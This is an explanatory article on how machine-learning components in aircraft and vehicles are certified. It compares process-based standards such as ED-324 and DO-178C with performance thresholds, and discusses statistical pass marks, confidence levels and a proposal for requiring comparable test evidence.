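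SMIRK's published safety case discloses more about its requirements, although no authority had to approve it. It sets a 7% limit on missed pedestrians, but testers need a confidence level as well as a limit to derive a pass mark. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, a detector with a true miss rate of 8% would meet the limit about 13% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 7%, the team could allow at most 56 misses, assuming independent encounters.

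The safety case covers SMIRK's learned component. It can't establish that real brakes and sensors would work, or that simulator results would hold on a road.

### Process or pass marks

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks ED-324 puts too much emphasis on development and too little on evaluating the finished model. The agency is concerned that a maker could follow a careful process, document everything, and still produce a poor model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. These include the expected error, the confidence in that figure, the effect of small changes in the input, and the model's behaviour outside its operational design domain.

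*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. So two developers could both supply a generalisation bound, one calculated from fresh test data and the other from a formula that puts the maximum error rate above 100%.

At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE, the drafters of ED-324, called their approach performance-based and described safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The thresholds come from requirements for the whole system, and the amount of work depends on how serious a failure would be. The process also protects against unknown weaknesses by excluding the most critical functions and learning in service.

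The drafters are right that one number can't suit every component. A detector that misses 7% of pedestrians in single frames may be good enough if the misses are scattered and a tracker fills the gaps. A collision-avoidance network that wrongly reports "clear of conflict" 7% of the time would be unacceptable.

DO-178C sets no maximum failure rate for code. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, with a limit of ten per billion hours at ASIL D, but it treats software errors through process requirements. Reviewers can read written software as well as the records of its development, but they cannot review a network's parameters in this way, so the safety argument for a network has to rely more on measured performance.

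Paul, Prince and colleagues explore another option in a 2026 report for the FAA, with a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway as their example. They build a safety argument around "overarching properties" of the product instead of a fixed list of development steps. The three properties are that the stated behaviour is what people need, that the product behaves as stated, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. The third is especially hard to show for a neural network, because engineers can't separate the extra behaviour from the rest by reading the parameters.

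A standard could let the permitted error rate vary between systems but specify how makers must show that they meet it. It could set a minimum confidence level, require test data that the developers have never seen, and list the tests that makers must repeat after retraining. Two makers with the same permitted error rate would then have to produce comparable evidence.
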